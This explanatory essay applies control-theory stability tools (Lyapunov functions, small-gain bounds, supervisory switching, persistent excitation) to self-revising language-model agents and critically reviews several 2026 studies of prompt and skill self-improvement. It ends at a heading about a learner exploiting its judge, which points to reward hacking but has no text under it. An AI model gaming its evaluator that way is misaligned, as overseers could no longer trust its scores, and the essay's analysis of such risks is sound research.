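For a hierarchy, a designer can start with one function per level and add them together. In the wholesaler's model, let q be the target's distance from 100 and z the gap between the forecast and its target. With the target frozen, z² falls every week. With the forecast settled at its target, q² falls for any b below 2. When both levels move, each disturbs the other:

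q' = (1 − b)q − bz

z' = (1 − a + b)z + bq

The sum q² + z² still falls as long as the improvement within each level outweighs the disturbance from the other. When a is 0.2, the sum falls every week for any b up to about 0.18. This proves stability even for a supervisor almost as fast as its learner.

Researchers usually give the two functions different weights before adding them. *Fixed-Time Input-to-State Stability for Singularly Perturbed Systems via Composite Lyapunov Functions* (2024) shows that, for one class of two-speed systems, such a sum proves stability whenever the ratio of the two speeds is small enough. The limit on the ratio depends on both the system and the chosen functions. In a worked example in *Contraction based stabilization of nonlinear singularly perturbed systems* (2015), the best weighted sum proves stability up to a ratio of 0.4246. The paper also plots the system's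 response at a ratio of 0.5, where the weighted sum can't show whether the system is stable.

A better function can cover much faster supervisors. With p for the forecast's distance from 100, consider

V = bp² − apq + aq²

Substituting the two weekly equations shows that V is multiplied each week by exactly 1 − a + ab, which is below 1 whenever b is below 1. V is positive away from the fixed point if b is above a/4, which is also when the loop oscillates. V therefore proves stability up to the exact limit, b = 1.

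With a at 0.2 and b at 0.5, and both the forecast and its target starting at 80, V is 200 in week 0, 180 in week 1 and 162 in week 2. It keeps falling by a tenth each week, even from week 6 to week 10, when the forecast is moving away from 100. V falls throughout because its middle term, −apq, reflects whether the forecast and the target are on the same side of 100, which a plain sum of squares does not.

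Theorems about noisy learning also allow levels to learn at similar speeds in some cases. *Convergence Rate in Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with State (Time)-Dependence* (2025) notes that, under stricter conditions on the corrections, the ratio between the two learning rates can stay fixed instead of shrinking to zero.

Finding the function is difficult because there is no general method for it. Failing to find a function does not show that a system is unstable. Deriving the exact function for the wholesaler's model relied on knowing both equations, and a designer of learning agents rarely knows the equivalent equations.

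### The small-gain theorem

The small-gain theorem requires knowing only the gain of each level, which is the largest factor by which the level can magnify the size of its input over time. If every gain is finite and the product of the gains around the loop is below 1, a disturbance shrinks each time it goes around the loop, so the loop is stable.

To apply it to the wholesaler, suppose the supervisor's target slowly slips back to a default value, at a rate called the leak, c. Measuring x and u from the loop's fixed point gives

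x' = x + a(u − x)

u' = (1 − c)u − bx

The forecaster's gain is 1, because a target that never moves more than ten cases away cannot push the forecast more than ten cases away. The supervisor's gain is b/c. If the forecast stayed ten cases too high, the supervisor would lower the target by 10b each week until the leak offset the reduction. By then the target would be 10b/c cases away. The theorem guarantees stability when b/c is below 1, so when c is 0.1, it applies if b is below 0.1.

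The exact limit is much higher. The eigenvalues stay inside the stable range as long as

b < 1 + c/a − c

which is 1.4 for these values. The theorem gives a limit fourteen times lower because it considers only the size of each reaction and not its direction. If someone reversed the supervisor's sign by mistake, so that it raised the target whenever the forecast was too high, the exact limit would be 0.1.

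This caution makes the guarantee robust. With b below 0.1, the loop stays stable even if the supervisor sees its results weeks or years late, because a delay does not magnify a signal. The theorem also applies to nonlinear levels, so it is useful when one level is a neural network that nobody fully understands, although the designer still has to establish a limit on the network's gain.

The theorem cannot be applied directly without the leak. If a forecast error of one case went uncorrected, the target would move by b every week indefinitely, so a small input could produce an unlimited output. The supervisor's gain is therefore infinite, and its product with the forecaster's gain cannot be below 1, even though the loop can be stable without the leak. An engineer could regroup the equations to give each part a finite gain, but that requires knowing more about the loop.

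Adding a leak to make the proof work weakens the supervisor's control. Suppose the leak pulls the forecast toward the faulty recorded figure of 80 cases with strength c, while the supervisor pulls it toward 100 with strength b. The forecast settles at (80c + 100b)/(c + b). If c is 0.1 and b is 0.1, it settles at 90, and within the range that the theorem covers, the supervisor removes less than half of the error. With b at 0.5, the forecast would settle at about 97, but proving stability would require another method.

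### Correct proofs about the wrong plant

A proof of stability applies to a model, and the real system may contain something that the model omits. In 1982 Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein constructed a counterexample that made such omissions a central issue in adaptive control. Their plant looked like the simple system 2/(s + 1), for which designers had adaptive rules with Lyapunov proofs. It also contained a faster component, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which hardly affects slow signals, so a designer might reasonably leave it out.

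The simple system is stable with any constant feedback gain, however large. The full system, which includes the omitted component, becomes unstable when the gain exceeds about 17, and it then oscillates at about 16.1 radians per second.

An adaptive rule can push the gain past that limit by itself. If a persistent disturbance affects the measured output, the error never reaches zero. The error and the output both contain the disturbance, so their product tends to keep the same sign. The rule uses this product to adjust the feedback gain, so the gain rises slowly for as long as the disturbance lasts. The system can appear to work well for a long time before the swings begin.

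Control engineers disagreed about how much the example proved. Rohrs and his colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms were not reliable enough for practical use, and Anderson writes that the counterexample "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms". The criterion of Kokotovic and colleagues supports the narrower conclusion that slow adaptation can tolerate omitted components if enough of the signal's energy lies at frequencies where the plant responds in the right direction.

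Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two kinds of remedy that followed. Some engineers kept the adaptive rule and required command signals rich enough to keep correcting the parameters. Others changed the rule, for example by adding a leak that pulls the gain back when it drifts upwards. As in the wholesaler's case, the leak introduces a steady error. Adaptive control remained possible with these remedies, but the counterexample showed that a proof for a simplified plant does not automatically carry over to the real one.

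A proof can offer too little protection even when every assumption holds, because signals that are proven to stay bounded may still grow large enough to destroy the equipment. Under the small-gain theorem, if the product of the gains is 0.5, a disturbance to the forecast can grow to at most twice its original size. If the product is 0.99, the loop is still stable, but the limit rises to a hundred times the original size. Some adaptive systems also show "bursting", in which a loop that has been quiet for a long time suddenly oscillates and then settles again.

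### Bounds for a three-level drone swarm

*Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (Bychkov, 2026) applies limits of this kind to three levels that learn at the same time. Every 20 milliseconds, each drone adjusts its controller by Hebbian learning, which changes connections according to the activity at their two ends. Every two seconds, a coordination level learns from the swarm's shared reward and sends a signal that speeds up or slows down the drones' learning. Every 20 seconds, a third level adjusts the drones' learning rules.

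The main theorem depends on five conditions:

- Each drone's connection weights decay towards zero, and the drone learns slowly enough for the decay to keep them bounded.
- The levels' update periods differ by at least set ratios.
- One update to a drone's weights changes the coordination policy by no more than a set amount.
- The third level takes limited steps.
- Six formal limits, called contracts, hold at the start. One of them caps the size of every weight update.

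Changes in the drones disturb the coordination level's inputs, so its learning problem keeps changing. Bychkov also assumes that the resulting loss is no larger than the loss calculated in a fixed reference environment, an assumption he calls central. The proof therefore does not cover one of the hardest parts of the interaction between levels.

For swarms of 10, 30 and 100 drones, the theorem limits the total loss of reward to 47.2, 75.1 and 129.3. These limits are about 47, 25 and 13 per cent of the best possible rewards, which Bychkov assumes to be 100, 300 and 1,000. All the figures come from substituting typical parameters into formulas, not from simulated or real flights.

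The limits are too loose to be much use to an engineer. Most of each limit comes from an estimate of how far the coordination policy could move, measured in total variation, where the maximum possible change is 1. With the published parameters, the estimate is about 2.05 for ten drones and 6.15 for a hundred, so it rules out no policy. For ten drones, it would rule out some policies only if the cap on each weight update were less than half as large.

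Bychkov also calculates what happens if the coordination level updates every 20 seconds instead of every two. This violates timescale separation at the top, because the third level also updates every 20 seconds. But the harm he calculates comes from the wider timescale gap between the drones and the coordination level. The estimated drift in the drones' representations during one coordination cycle rises from 0.05 to 0.5, because the calculation adds up 1,000 possible steps in the same direction instead of 100. A slower supervisor helps when the learner settles between the supervisor's updates, but if the learner keeps drifting, the supervisor acts on older information.

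The paper is more cautious about the third level, which measures how far the current learning rules are from breaking a contract and allows an update only if the step is shorter than that distance. This protects the next step but not an unlimited number of steps of the same size, since each one could reduce the distance. The third level therefore has to keep measuring the distance and take smaller steps as it shrinks. Bychkov acknowledges that even if all the conditions hold, the error can oscillate indefinitely within its bound.

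### A language model that revises its own method of improvement

Some language-model agents now learn at two speeds without a proof of stability. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes one built around a version of Google's Gemma model whose weights never change. The agent keeps a task skill, a text file with instructions for its work, and revises it after examining a failed task. To make these revisions, it follows five other files, together called the meta-skill, which cover how to diagnose a failure, which earlier attempts to consult, how many alternatives to try, what edit to propose and how to apply it.

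By default, the agent revises the meta-skill once every two rounds of task-skill revision. It uses a summary of the recent rounds, including how much the revised skills improved on their predecessors. Wang and colleagues update the meta-skill less often than the task skills because updating it after every round would expose it to the noise of single examples. A minimum wait between switches, called a dwell time, serves a similar purpose for a supervisor that switches between options.

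They tested the agent on questions about office documents (OfficeQA), questions that require web searches (SealQA) and household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld):

| Version | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.8% | 29.2% | 92.3% |
| Fixed, hand-written skill | 36.1% | 29.4% | 90.4% |
| Task skill evolves | 48.9% | 37.2% | 92.3% |
| Task skill and meta-skill evolve | 55.3% | 45.3% | 94.2% |

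The final step adds 6.4 points on OfficeQA and 8.1 on SealQA. But the version with a fixed meta-skill also tried only one revision at a time and could not borrow ideas from other lines of development, so these gains combine the effect of the slower level with that of a wider search.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the number of rounds between meta-skill updates. OfficeQA accuracy was 48.9 per cent with two rounds, 41.4 with four and 39.8 with eight. Results on the other two tests were also slightly worse with eight rounds than with two. If the meta-skill is updated too rarely, its changes may address problems that the task skill has already solved, much as a slow coordination level would use outdated information about the drones.

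The experiment did not test a gap of one round, so it does not show when updates become too frequent. It also kept the number of meta-skill updates at three, so the run with the longest gap had 24 rounds and the run with the shortest had six. On OfficeQA, the run with the shortest gap scored 48.9 per cent, the same as the agent without an evolving meta-skill and 6.4 points below the main result. That run differed from the one behind the main result by only one round and one meta-skill update, so chance differences between runs may be as large as the reported benefit.

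None of the three methods carries over easily to such an agent. A rewrite of a text file has no natural size, so it is hard to define a learning rate or a gain. Nobody has shown that the task skill settles while the meta-skill is frozen, either. But one part of the design resembles a Lyapunov function. A revised task skill is accepted as a starting point for further revisions only if it scores strictly higher than its predecessor on a set of validation tasks. If that set has 50 tasks, each marked right or wrong, a chain of accepted revisions can contain at most 50 improvements.

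This guarantees only that the recorded validation score eventually stops rising. The score on new tasks could still fall, because some improvements may come from luck or from overfitting to the validation set. The meta-skill has even less protection, because the agent adopts a revised meta-skill before testing whether it produces better revisions. The effects of a poor meta-skill appear only later, when its branch produces weaker task skills and becomes less likely to supply the next starting point.

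Keeping the upper level fixed avoids that risk. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent called Recuris changes its stored skills, how it chooses among them, and how it tracks progress. The process that proposes these changes and the test that accepts or rejects them stay fixed. Recuris raised task success in 35 of 37 combinations of model and benchmark, but it cannot correct any systematic fault in its method of diagnosing failures.

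## Switching or selecting instead of correcting continuously

A supervisor can also choose between complete alternatives instead of adjusting a learner's settings. It might keep several controllers ready and activate one, or save every version of an agent's instructions and return to an earlier one. Choosing removes the risk of a correction that is slightly too large, but the supervisor can still pick the wrong alternative or switch too often.

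### A bank of controllers

Control engineers have a well-developed version of this idea, which they call supervisory control. Stephen Morse gave it its present form in the 1990s. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse, in *Overcoming the limitations of adaptive control by means of logic-based switching*, describe a bank of ready-made controllers and a supervisor with three parts:

- A set of estimators, one for each model of the system that the designer considers possible. Each estimator predicts what the system would do if its model were correct.
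- A score for each model, which adds up its squared prediction errors. Old errors can fade from the score.
- A switching rule, which puts to work the controller designed for the model with the lowest score.

Suppose a bather does not know whether one notch of a shower handle changes the temperature by two degrees or by six. The two-degree controller turns the handle half a notch for each degree of error, and the six-degree controller turns it a sixth of a notch. The water is five degrees too cold, each notch actually changes it by six degrees, and the supervisor starts with the two-degree controller. This controller turns the handle 2.5 notches, which warms the water by 15 degrees and leaves it ten degrees too hot. If the supervisor kept using this controller, the error would double with every turn. But the two-degree model's prediction was wrong by ten degrees and the six-degree model's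 was exact, so the supervisor switches to the six-degree controller, and the next turn brings the water to the right temperature.

Ashby's homeostat also switched between settings, but it had to try each one to learn whether it worked. Here a single turn of the handle tests every model at once, including those whose controllers are idle. Hespanha writes in *Control Using Logic & Switching* that trying controllers in a fixed order is ineffective when there are many. In one of his examples, the best single linear controller can cope with a gain uncertain by a factor of four, while a switched bank of controllers can cope with a factor of forty.

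### Why the bank is stable

The stability argument relies on four properties:

1. Matching: at least one model predicts the system well.
2. Detectability: if one controller stays in use and its model's prediction errors are small, the whole state of the system is close to where it should be, including the parts that nobody measures.
3. Small error: the errors of the models that the supervisor selects add up to no more than a fixed multiple of the best model's errors.
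4. Non-destabilisation: switching between controllers preserves detectability.

Matching means that at least one model has small errors, and the small-error property ensures that the selected model does too. The system stays detectable through the switches, so the selected model's small errors keep the state small.

The supervisor does not have to identify the true model. Once the water is right and the handle is still, the two-degree and six-degree models both correctly predict no change, so a small prediction error does not prove a model right. Detectability makes this harmless, because as long as the water behaves as the selected model predicts, that model's controller works as its designer intended, whatever the plumbing is like.

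Matching is harder to ensure because the designer must have thought of a suitable model. The theory allows for noise and small omissions from the models, but it guarantees nothing if the real system resembles none of the models in the bank.

The third and fourth properties conflict. Keeping the selected model's error small requires switching to whichever model has the lowest score, whereas preserving detectability usually requires switching slowly. Fast switching can make a system unstable even if each controller would stabilize it alone. Suppose a system has two errors, x and y. Controller A replaces x with 2y and sets y to zero, and controller B replaces y with 2x and sets x to zero. Either controller alone removes both errors in two steps. If they alternate, errors of 1 and 1 become 2 and 0, then 0 and 4, then 8 and 0, and the nonzero error keeps doubling. Proving each controller stable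 with its own Lyapunov function therefore doesn't prove that the switched system is stable.

### Hysteresis and dwell time

Engineers have two standard ways to prevent very rapid switching, which they call chattering. They can switch only when the alternative is better by a set margin (hysteresis), or they can require a minimum wait between switches (dwell time).

Suppose the wholesaler runs a slow forecaster, A, and a fast one, B, side by side and scores each by its total squared error, in hundreds of squared cases. They do about equally well for six weeks, but in week 7 demand starts to drift and A's errors grow much larger. The last three columns show which forecaster each rule would use.

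| Week | A's score | B's score | Lowest score | 20% margin | Four-week wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | A | A | A |
| 2 | 22 | 21 | B | A | A |
| 3 | 31 | 33 | A | A | A |
| 4 | 43 | 42 | B | A | A |
| 5 | 52 | 54 | A | A | A |
| 6 | 64 | 63 | B | A | A |
| 7 | 94 | 75 | B | B | A |
| 8 | 124 | 87 | B | B | A |
| 9 | 154 | 99 | B | B | B |

Picking the lowest score causes five switches in the first six weeks, all due to chance. With hysteresis, the supervisor drops A only when A's score reaches 1.2 times the lowest. This happens in week 7, when A's score of 94 exceeds the threshold of 90. With a dwell time, the supervisor compares the scores only in weeks 1, 5 and 9. It also switches only once, but two weeks later, in week 9.

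This delay is the main objection to a fixed dwell time. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003) point out in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems* that the active controller's performance may deteriorate to an unacceptable level before the rule permits a switch. In some nonlinear systems, the state can even go to infinity during the wait. Unlike Sutton's θ, a proportional margin also leads to the same choices in any units of measurement.

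A margin of h also limits the number of switches. When the supervisor selects a candidate, that candidate has the lowest score. When the supervisor drops it, its score is 1 + h times the lowest. The lowest score cannot have fallen in the meantime, because totals only rise, so the candidate's own score must have grown by a factor of at least 1 + h while it was in use. For m candidates, Hespanha and colleagues derive the limit

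switches ≤ 1 + m + m × log(best final score / lowest initial score) / log(1 + h)

If the right model's errors die away, its score levels off and switching eventually stops. With persistent noise it may never stop. But if an error's weight in the score fades at a rate of 2λ, the guaranteed average time between switches, after any initial burst, is

log(1 + h) / (2λm)

With two candidates, a margin of 20 per cent and λ at 0.01 per week, this is about 4.6 weeks. With 20 candidates it is less than half a week. Restoring the original guarantee would take a margin of about 520 per cent, so the supervisor would keep a controller until its score was about six times the lowest. The small-error guarantee also gets looser, because the selected models' errors can add up to m(1 + h) times the best model's score. That multiple is 2.4 with two candidates and about 124 with 20 candidates and the wider margin.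 These are worst cases, but adding candidates to make a match more likely does weaken the other guarantees.

### Undoing changes that did not pay

A bank can score controllers that are not in use. An agent that modifies itself during a single run usually has no such comparison, because it never finds out how its old version would have done. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, proposed comparing the rate of reward before and after each change. Their agent saves the old values whenever it changes its policy, and from time to time it runs this check:

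1. Calculate the average reward per unit of time since the latest surviving checkpoint, and since the checkpoint before that (or since the start, if there is none).
2. If the first rate is higher, keep the changes and record a new checkpoint.
3. Otherwise, restore the policy as it was at the latest checkpoint, delete that checkpoint and go back to step 1.

Suppose an agent has earned 10 units of reward by time 100, when it makes its first change. By time 200 it has 30 units and makes a second change, and by time 300 it has 42. It has averaged 0.12 units of reward per unit of time since the second change but 0.16 since the first, so it undoes the second. It keeps the first change because 0.16 is higher than its lifetime average of 0.14.

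An early change gets credit for everything that happens later, including improvements it made possible. Time spent learning also counts, so a change that makes the agent search for longer must bring enough extra reward to make up for the added time.

The outcome depends on when the agent runs the check. If it had waited until time 400 and its total had reached 75 by then, the rate since the second change would have been 0.225, compared with 0.217 since the first, and the agent would have kept the second change. Schmidhuber and colleagues saw no good general way to choose the time in advance, and they let the agent learn when to check.

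One test of the success-story algorithm used an agent that searched for programs to reach goals in a maze. After each success, the agent made the instructions in the successful program more likely in later searches. The number of goals rose from four to seven during the run. When the agent carried its experience from one set of goals to the next, it needed 1.82 million steps without the algorithm and 873,000 with it, each at its best learning rate. The algorithm kept about 6 per cent of the modifications. It also made the learning rate matter much less. With the algorithm, the agent solved every task at every rate from 0.01 to 0.95, but without it, the agent failed on many goals at large rates.

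The maze was a favourable test because a program that reaches a goal once will reach it again. In a noisy world the check is weak, because each change is tested on only one history. If the wholesaler's agent earned reward for profit and the whole market boomed, the agent would keep its latest changes whether or not they had helped.

### A prompt that swung between extremes

In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) compared two supervisors, one that steers and one that selects. They used Pythia, a system in which a language model rewrites its own prompt for classifying clinical notes. Clinicians had labelled 400 notes for shortness of breath, chest pain and Long COVID "brain fog". Pythia used 200 of these notes for development, and the experimenters kept the other 200 for validation.

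The first prompt contained only the name of the symptom. In each of seven rounds, Pythia classified the development notes and measured sensitivity (the share of true cases it found) and specificity (the share of other notes it correctly cleared). It then picked a measure below its threshold, giving priority to sensitivity. Finally, it explained the relevant errors and revised the prompt to prevent them.

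For brain fog, the rarest symptom, validation sensitivity swung between 0 and 1, falling to 0 in rounds 3 and 6. A revision meant to reduce false alarms made the prompt miss real cases, and the attempt to recover those cases overshot. A loop gain that is too high would produce the same behaviour, and Pythia had no way to make a rewrite half as strong. Accuracy stayed between 95 and 97 per cent even in the rounds when the prompt found no cases, because so few notes mentioned brain fog.

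The experimenters then tried two supervisors separately. A guiding agent watched the results and, whenever a round brought no improvement, told Pythia to abandon its current direction and try another. A selector let all seven rounds finish and then chose the prompt with the best score on the development notes. The score was F1, which is twice the number of correct detections divided by the sum of the notes flagged and the true cases. The table gives F1 on the validation notes:

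| Symptom | Share of notes | Unsupervised, round 1 | Unsupervised, round 7 | Guiding agent | Selector | Best round in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Cagan and colleagues conclude that selecting afterwards stabilises such a system better than intervening. They report that the guiding agent reduced the oscillation on the development notes but made overfitting worse. For brain fog, F1 reached 0.47 on those notes but was 0.00 on the validation notes. The research group's web summary, CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), contradicts the paper by saying that the oscillations intensified under the guiding agent.

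### How far the clinical result goes

The case against the guiding agent depends on the roughly six notes, 3 per cent of the 200, that were true cases of brain fog. A word list that flagged every note scored an F1 of 0.058, which confirms the count because six true cases in 200 would give that score. A prompt that flagged two notes and was right about one would score 0.25, so a single patient could account for the whole difference between the selector and the guiding agent.

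For the other two symptoms, chest pain and shortness of breath, the guiding agent did better than the unsupervised final round, and it matched the selector for shortness of breath. Its development and validation scores were also close, at 0.73 and 0.64 for chest pain and 0.70 and 0.75 for shortness of breath. F1 for shortness of breath, the most common symptom, fell by 45 per cent between the first round and the last, compared with 17 per cent for chest pain, so the damage from continued optimisation did not rise steadily with rarity, contrary to what the paper suggests.

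The selector picked round 1 for all three symptoms. Stopping after one round would have produced the same prompts with a fraction of the computing, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of selecting from the benefit of stopping early. A fairer test of selection would need tasks on which later rounds bring real improvements. The brain fog prompt did improve in round 2, but the selector still picked round 1.

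The study shows that the latest version of a self-revising agent can be much worse than an earlier one, and that storing the earlier versions is an easy safeguard. This safeguard works only if the agent can finish its revisions before anyone relies on it. If a hospital had used each new prompt as it appeared, the prompts from rounds 3 and 6 would have missed every case of brain fog, and selecting a better prompt later could not have helped those patients.

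### Choosing on a noisy score

Selection can also overfit, a problem statisticians call the optimiser's curse. If seven prompts are equally good but their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will on average be nearly 7 points above that prompt's true level. Agents that accept any revision with a higher score run the same risk in every round. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) illustrates how such agents can lose their early gains in later rounds.

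Several proposals from 2026, including *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues) and *PACE*, therefore use a statistical test to decide whether to accept a revision. *SAGE* compares the old and new versions task by task and accepts the revision only if its wins reliably outweigh its losses. Such a test acts like hysteresis, with a margin that depends on how noisy the evidence is.

Here too, requiring a margin means rejecting some real improvements. Suppose the two versions get different results on 13 tasks. The simple rule accepts the new version if it wins at least 7 of them, while a test at the 5 per cent level requires 10. If the new version is better and wins each of these tasks with probability 0.6, the simple rule accepts it 77 per cent of the time and the test only 17 per cent. If it is worse and wins with probability 0.4, the simple rule accepts it 23 per cent of the time and the test less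 than 1 per cent. The test is therefore useful when most proposed revisions are harmful, but it gives up most of the progress when half of them are good.

This trade-off may explain why the statistical tests that Hu and Tang tried in *TAME* (2026) did not beat simple acceptance on the final score over whole runs. *TAME* also describes a change that no test of present performance can catch. Deleting one of several overlapping rules in an agent's instructions alters no measured result, and the loss appears only when another model runs the same instructions. In supervisory control terms, the measured error is small but part of the state is hidden, so detectability fails.

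An agent can also select using more than the score. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent chose its final prompt by considering the whole history of its attempts, and picked one that it had never validated. That prompt scored 52.0 per cent on 150 test questions, compared with 49.3 per cent for the prompt with the best validation score. The gap is four questions, which is too few to show that choosing by judgement works better than choosing by validation score.

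### Steering with an independent judge

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Improver*, combined an active supervisor with a separate decision about what to keep. Their system, Semantic PID-RSI, revises an agent that reads medical reports and CT scans of patients with stomach cancer. The agent estimates how deeply the tumour has grown, whether it has reached the lymph nodes, and which patients are at greater risk of dying. The system changes only the program of instructions around the underlying model.

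In each round, a second language model proposes five revisions, and three analyses examine them in parallel. Their names come from the three terms of a PID controller:

- P asks whether the revision addresses errors that the agent makes now.
- I compares the revision with earlier attempts, including failures.
- D predicts how far the effects will spread and what might get worse.

Each analysis scores every proposal from 0 to 4. A reviewer shortlists two, the system tries both on 20 patients, and the better candidate advances to the full development set. An independent judge with fixed criteria then decides whether that candidate replaces the retained program. The resemblance to a PID controller is loose because the analyses are written arguments, so PID stability theory does not apply.

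The results below are averages over the three tasks, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance:

| Method | Development, before | Development, after | Test, before | Test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | 71.55 | 73.99 | 68.50 | 69.13 |
| Penguin-RSI | 71.55 | 74.35 | 68.50 | 68.96 |
| ACE | 71.55 | 73.31 | 68.50 | 68.02 |
| Semantic PID-RSI | 71.26 | 73.56 | 67.38 | 70.30 |

All four methods improved by about two or three points on the development patients, but only Semantic PID-RSI kept its whole gain on new patients. The difference was clearest for lymph nodes, where the other three methods improved on the development set but got worse on the test set. Semantic PID-RSI gained 3.5 points there on the development set and 2.6 on the test set.

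The gain of 2.92 points is less impressive beside the other baselines. The same model scored 69.21 with no agent, so the original agent had lowered the score, and much of the gain reversed that loss. The paper also reports scores of 67.38, 68.50 and 69.38 for the unrevised agent on this model in different comparisons, a spread of two points.

### Which part deserves the credit

Most of the gain came from predicting survival, where the score rose from 59.11 to 65.38. Chen and colleagues repeated that search with one analysis removed at a time:

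| Version | Survival score on test patients |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 59.11 |
| Without I (past attempts) | 60.15 |
| Without P (current errors) | 60.59 |
| Without D (expected effects) | 63.24 |
| All three | 65.38 |

Every revised version included the judge, so the differences between those versions come from the steering or from chance. Taken at face value, these differences contradict the idea that active intervention is harmful in itself. With the judge and two of the analyses, the gain could be as small as one point, and adding the third analysis raised it to more than six. The memory of failed attempts seems to matter most, but Cagan's guiding agent, as described, reacted only to the latest comparison.

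Chance could account for much of this. The test set had 108 patients, of whom 46 died, so a single score has a standard error of roughly five points. Comparing versions on the same patients cancels some of that error, but one search per version is not enough to rank the three analyses.

None of the ablations removed the judge, so they cannot show what it contributed. The record of the full search offers partial evidence. By round 8 the candidate's development score had dropped to 60.28, below the original agent's 64.18. The score recovered to 67.26 in round 16, and the judge kept that program. The round 18 candidate was worse again, with a test score of 63.20 against 65.38 for the kept program. If the system had used its latest program at that point, it would have lost about a third of its gain.

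The judge was not especially strict, though. In one round it accepted two extra scan images per patient for an improvement of 0.97 points on 108 development patients, even though the system's own audit had flagged a prompt change as a possible cause of the improvement. The judge may be more useful for letting the search pass through bad versions without adopting them than for detecting small differences.

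Cagan and colleagues tested steering and selection separately but never together, and Chen and colleagues never tested their steering without the judge. Separating the two effects would require running the same tasks with steering alone, with a judge alone, with both, and with neither, and repeating each run often enough to measure variation due to chance. Another run that stopped after the first round would show whether continued revision was worthwhile.

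## When the supervisor's evidence is uninformative or corrupted

A supervisor can have a safe gain, change slowly enough and keep every good earlier version, but still fail because its evidence is poor. The evidence may contain too little information to tell a good setting from a bad one. Or training may have taught the learner to produce whatever scores well, so that a high score no longer indicates good work.

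### Bursting

Anderson, who later reviewed the failures of adaptive control, linked bursting in 1985 to signals that vary too little. With such signals, a controller can run quietly for days, lose control and recover without any repair. In his example, an output y responds to an input u according to

dy/dt + cy = bu

This could describe a heated room, where y is how many degrees warmer the room is than the air outside, u is the heater's power in kilowatts, b is how fast each kilowatt warms the room, and c is how fast the room loses heat. Under constant power, y settles at (b/c)u. If b is 2 and c is 0.1, with time in hours, one kilowatt keeps the room 20 degrees warmer than the air outside. Values of 0.4 and 0.02 predict the same 20 degrees, as does any other pair with the same ratio, so temperature readings can determine only b/c, however long the room stays at that temperature.

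The controller needs to know b and c separately. Suppose it resets the power every hour to

u = (estimate of c × y + 0.5 × (target − y)) / estimate of b

With the right estimates, this removes 48 per cent of any temperature error in an hour. If both estimates shrink in proportion, the controller treats the heater as weaker than it is and corrects harder:

| Estimate of b | Estimate of c | Predicted temperature at 1 kW | Share of error corrected each hour | Result |
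|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 48% | Settles |
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 95% | Settles |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 20 | 190% | Shrinking swings |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 238% | Growing swings |

Measurement noise keeps causing small changes in the estimates. If a change alters their ratio, the predicted temperature is wrong and the controller soon reverses the change. Changes that scale both estimates together cause no error, so the controller doesn't correct them and they can add up over days.

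Once the estimates reach the last row, a draught that cools the room by 0.1 degrees is enough to start a burst. Six hours later the error is about 0.7 degrees, and the heater has gone from 0.4 to 1.8 kilowatts in one hour. These swings provide the missing information. According to the estimates, an error of half a degree should have shrunk to a quarter, but the room overshot by 0.7 degrees the other way, which is only possible if the heater is stronger than estimated. The controller raises its estimate of b and regains control. The room temperature then settles, and the estimates can drift again.

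A supervisor of learning can drift in the same way. If the wholesaler's orders and forecast both stay at 100 cases, every learning rate gives the same forecast, so the supervisor can't tell from the errors which rate would suit the next change in the market.

### Persistent excitation and its cost

The signals that prevent this drift are called persistently exciting. Annaswamy and Fradkov give the formal condition. Let φ be the vector of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, which for the room is (u, −y). The signals are persistently exciting if there is a window length T and a positive number α such that, for every starting time t,

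φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ + φ(t+1)φ(t+1)ᵀ + … + φ(t+T)φ(t+T)ᵀ ≥ αI

where I is the identity matrix. Put another way, for every direction v of length 1, the sum of (v·φ)² over the window must be at least α. At a constant 1 kilowatt and 20 degrees, φ is (1, −20). The direction that scales both estimates together is proportional to (20, 1), and its product with φ is 20 − 20 = 0. The sum in that direction stays at zero however long the window, so the condition fails. It has to hold in every window because noise will start the drift again after any single informative episode.

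For the systems Annaswamy and Fradkov review, persistent excitation prevents bursting and guarantees that the estimates converge to the true parameters. As they stress, a controller can track its target well without persistent excitation, so good tracking is no evidence that the estimates are right.

The simplest remedy is to stop adapting whenever the signals vary too little, since frozen estimates cannot drift. The designer must then choose how much variation is enough, and a controller that has stopped adapting may fail to adjust for slow wear in the heater.

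Another remedy is to add a test signal. If the controller pauses its feedback and alternates the power hourly between 0.8 and 1.2 kilowatts, the temperature moves 0.2 degrees either side of its target. The correct estimates predict these hourly changes of 0.4 degrees, whereas the drifted ones in the last row of the table predict less than 0.1. The drawback is that the room never quite holds its target temperature. Such a test would be more expensive for a wholesaler, who might, for example, run an occasional promotion just to measure its effect.

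*MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) uses a third remedy. In its example, the input is usually tiny compared with the noise, and the estimated parameter drifts without limit. When a large input arrives, the drifted parameter causes a burst of error. The paper prevents this by penalising the parameter's distance from a constant initial estimate. Like the leak in the wholesaler's target, this penalty introduces an error if the initial estimate is wrong. Some methods cited in *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (2025) instead store informative measurements and keep learning from them alongside new ones, which works until the system changes and the stored measurements go out of date.

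### How a learner comes to exploit its judge

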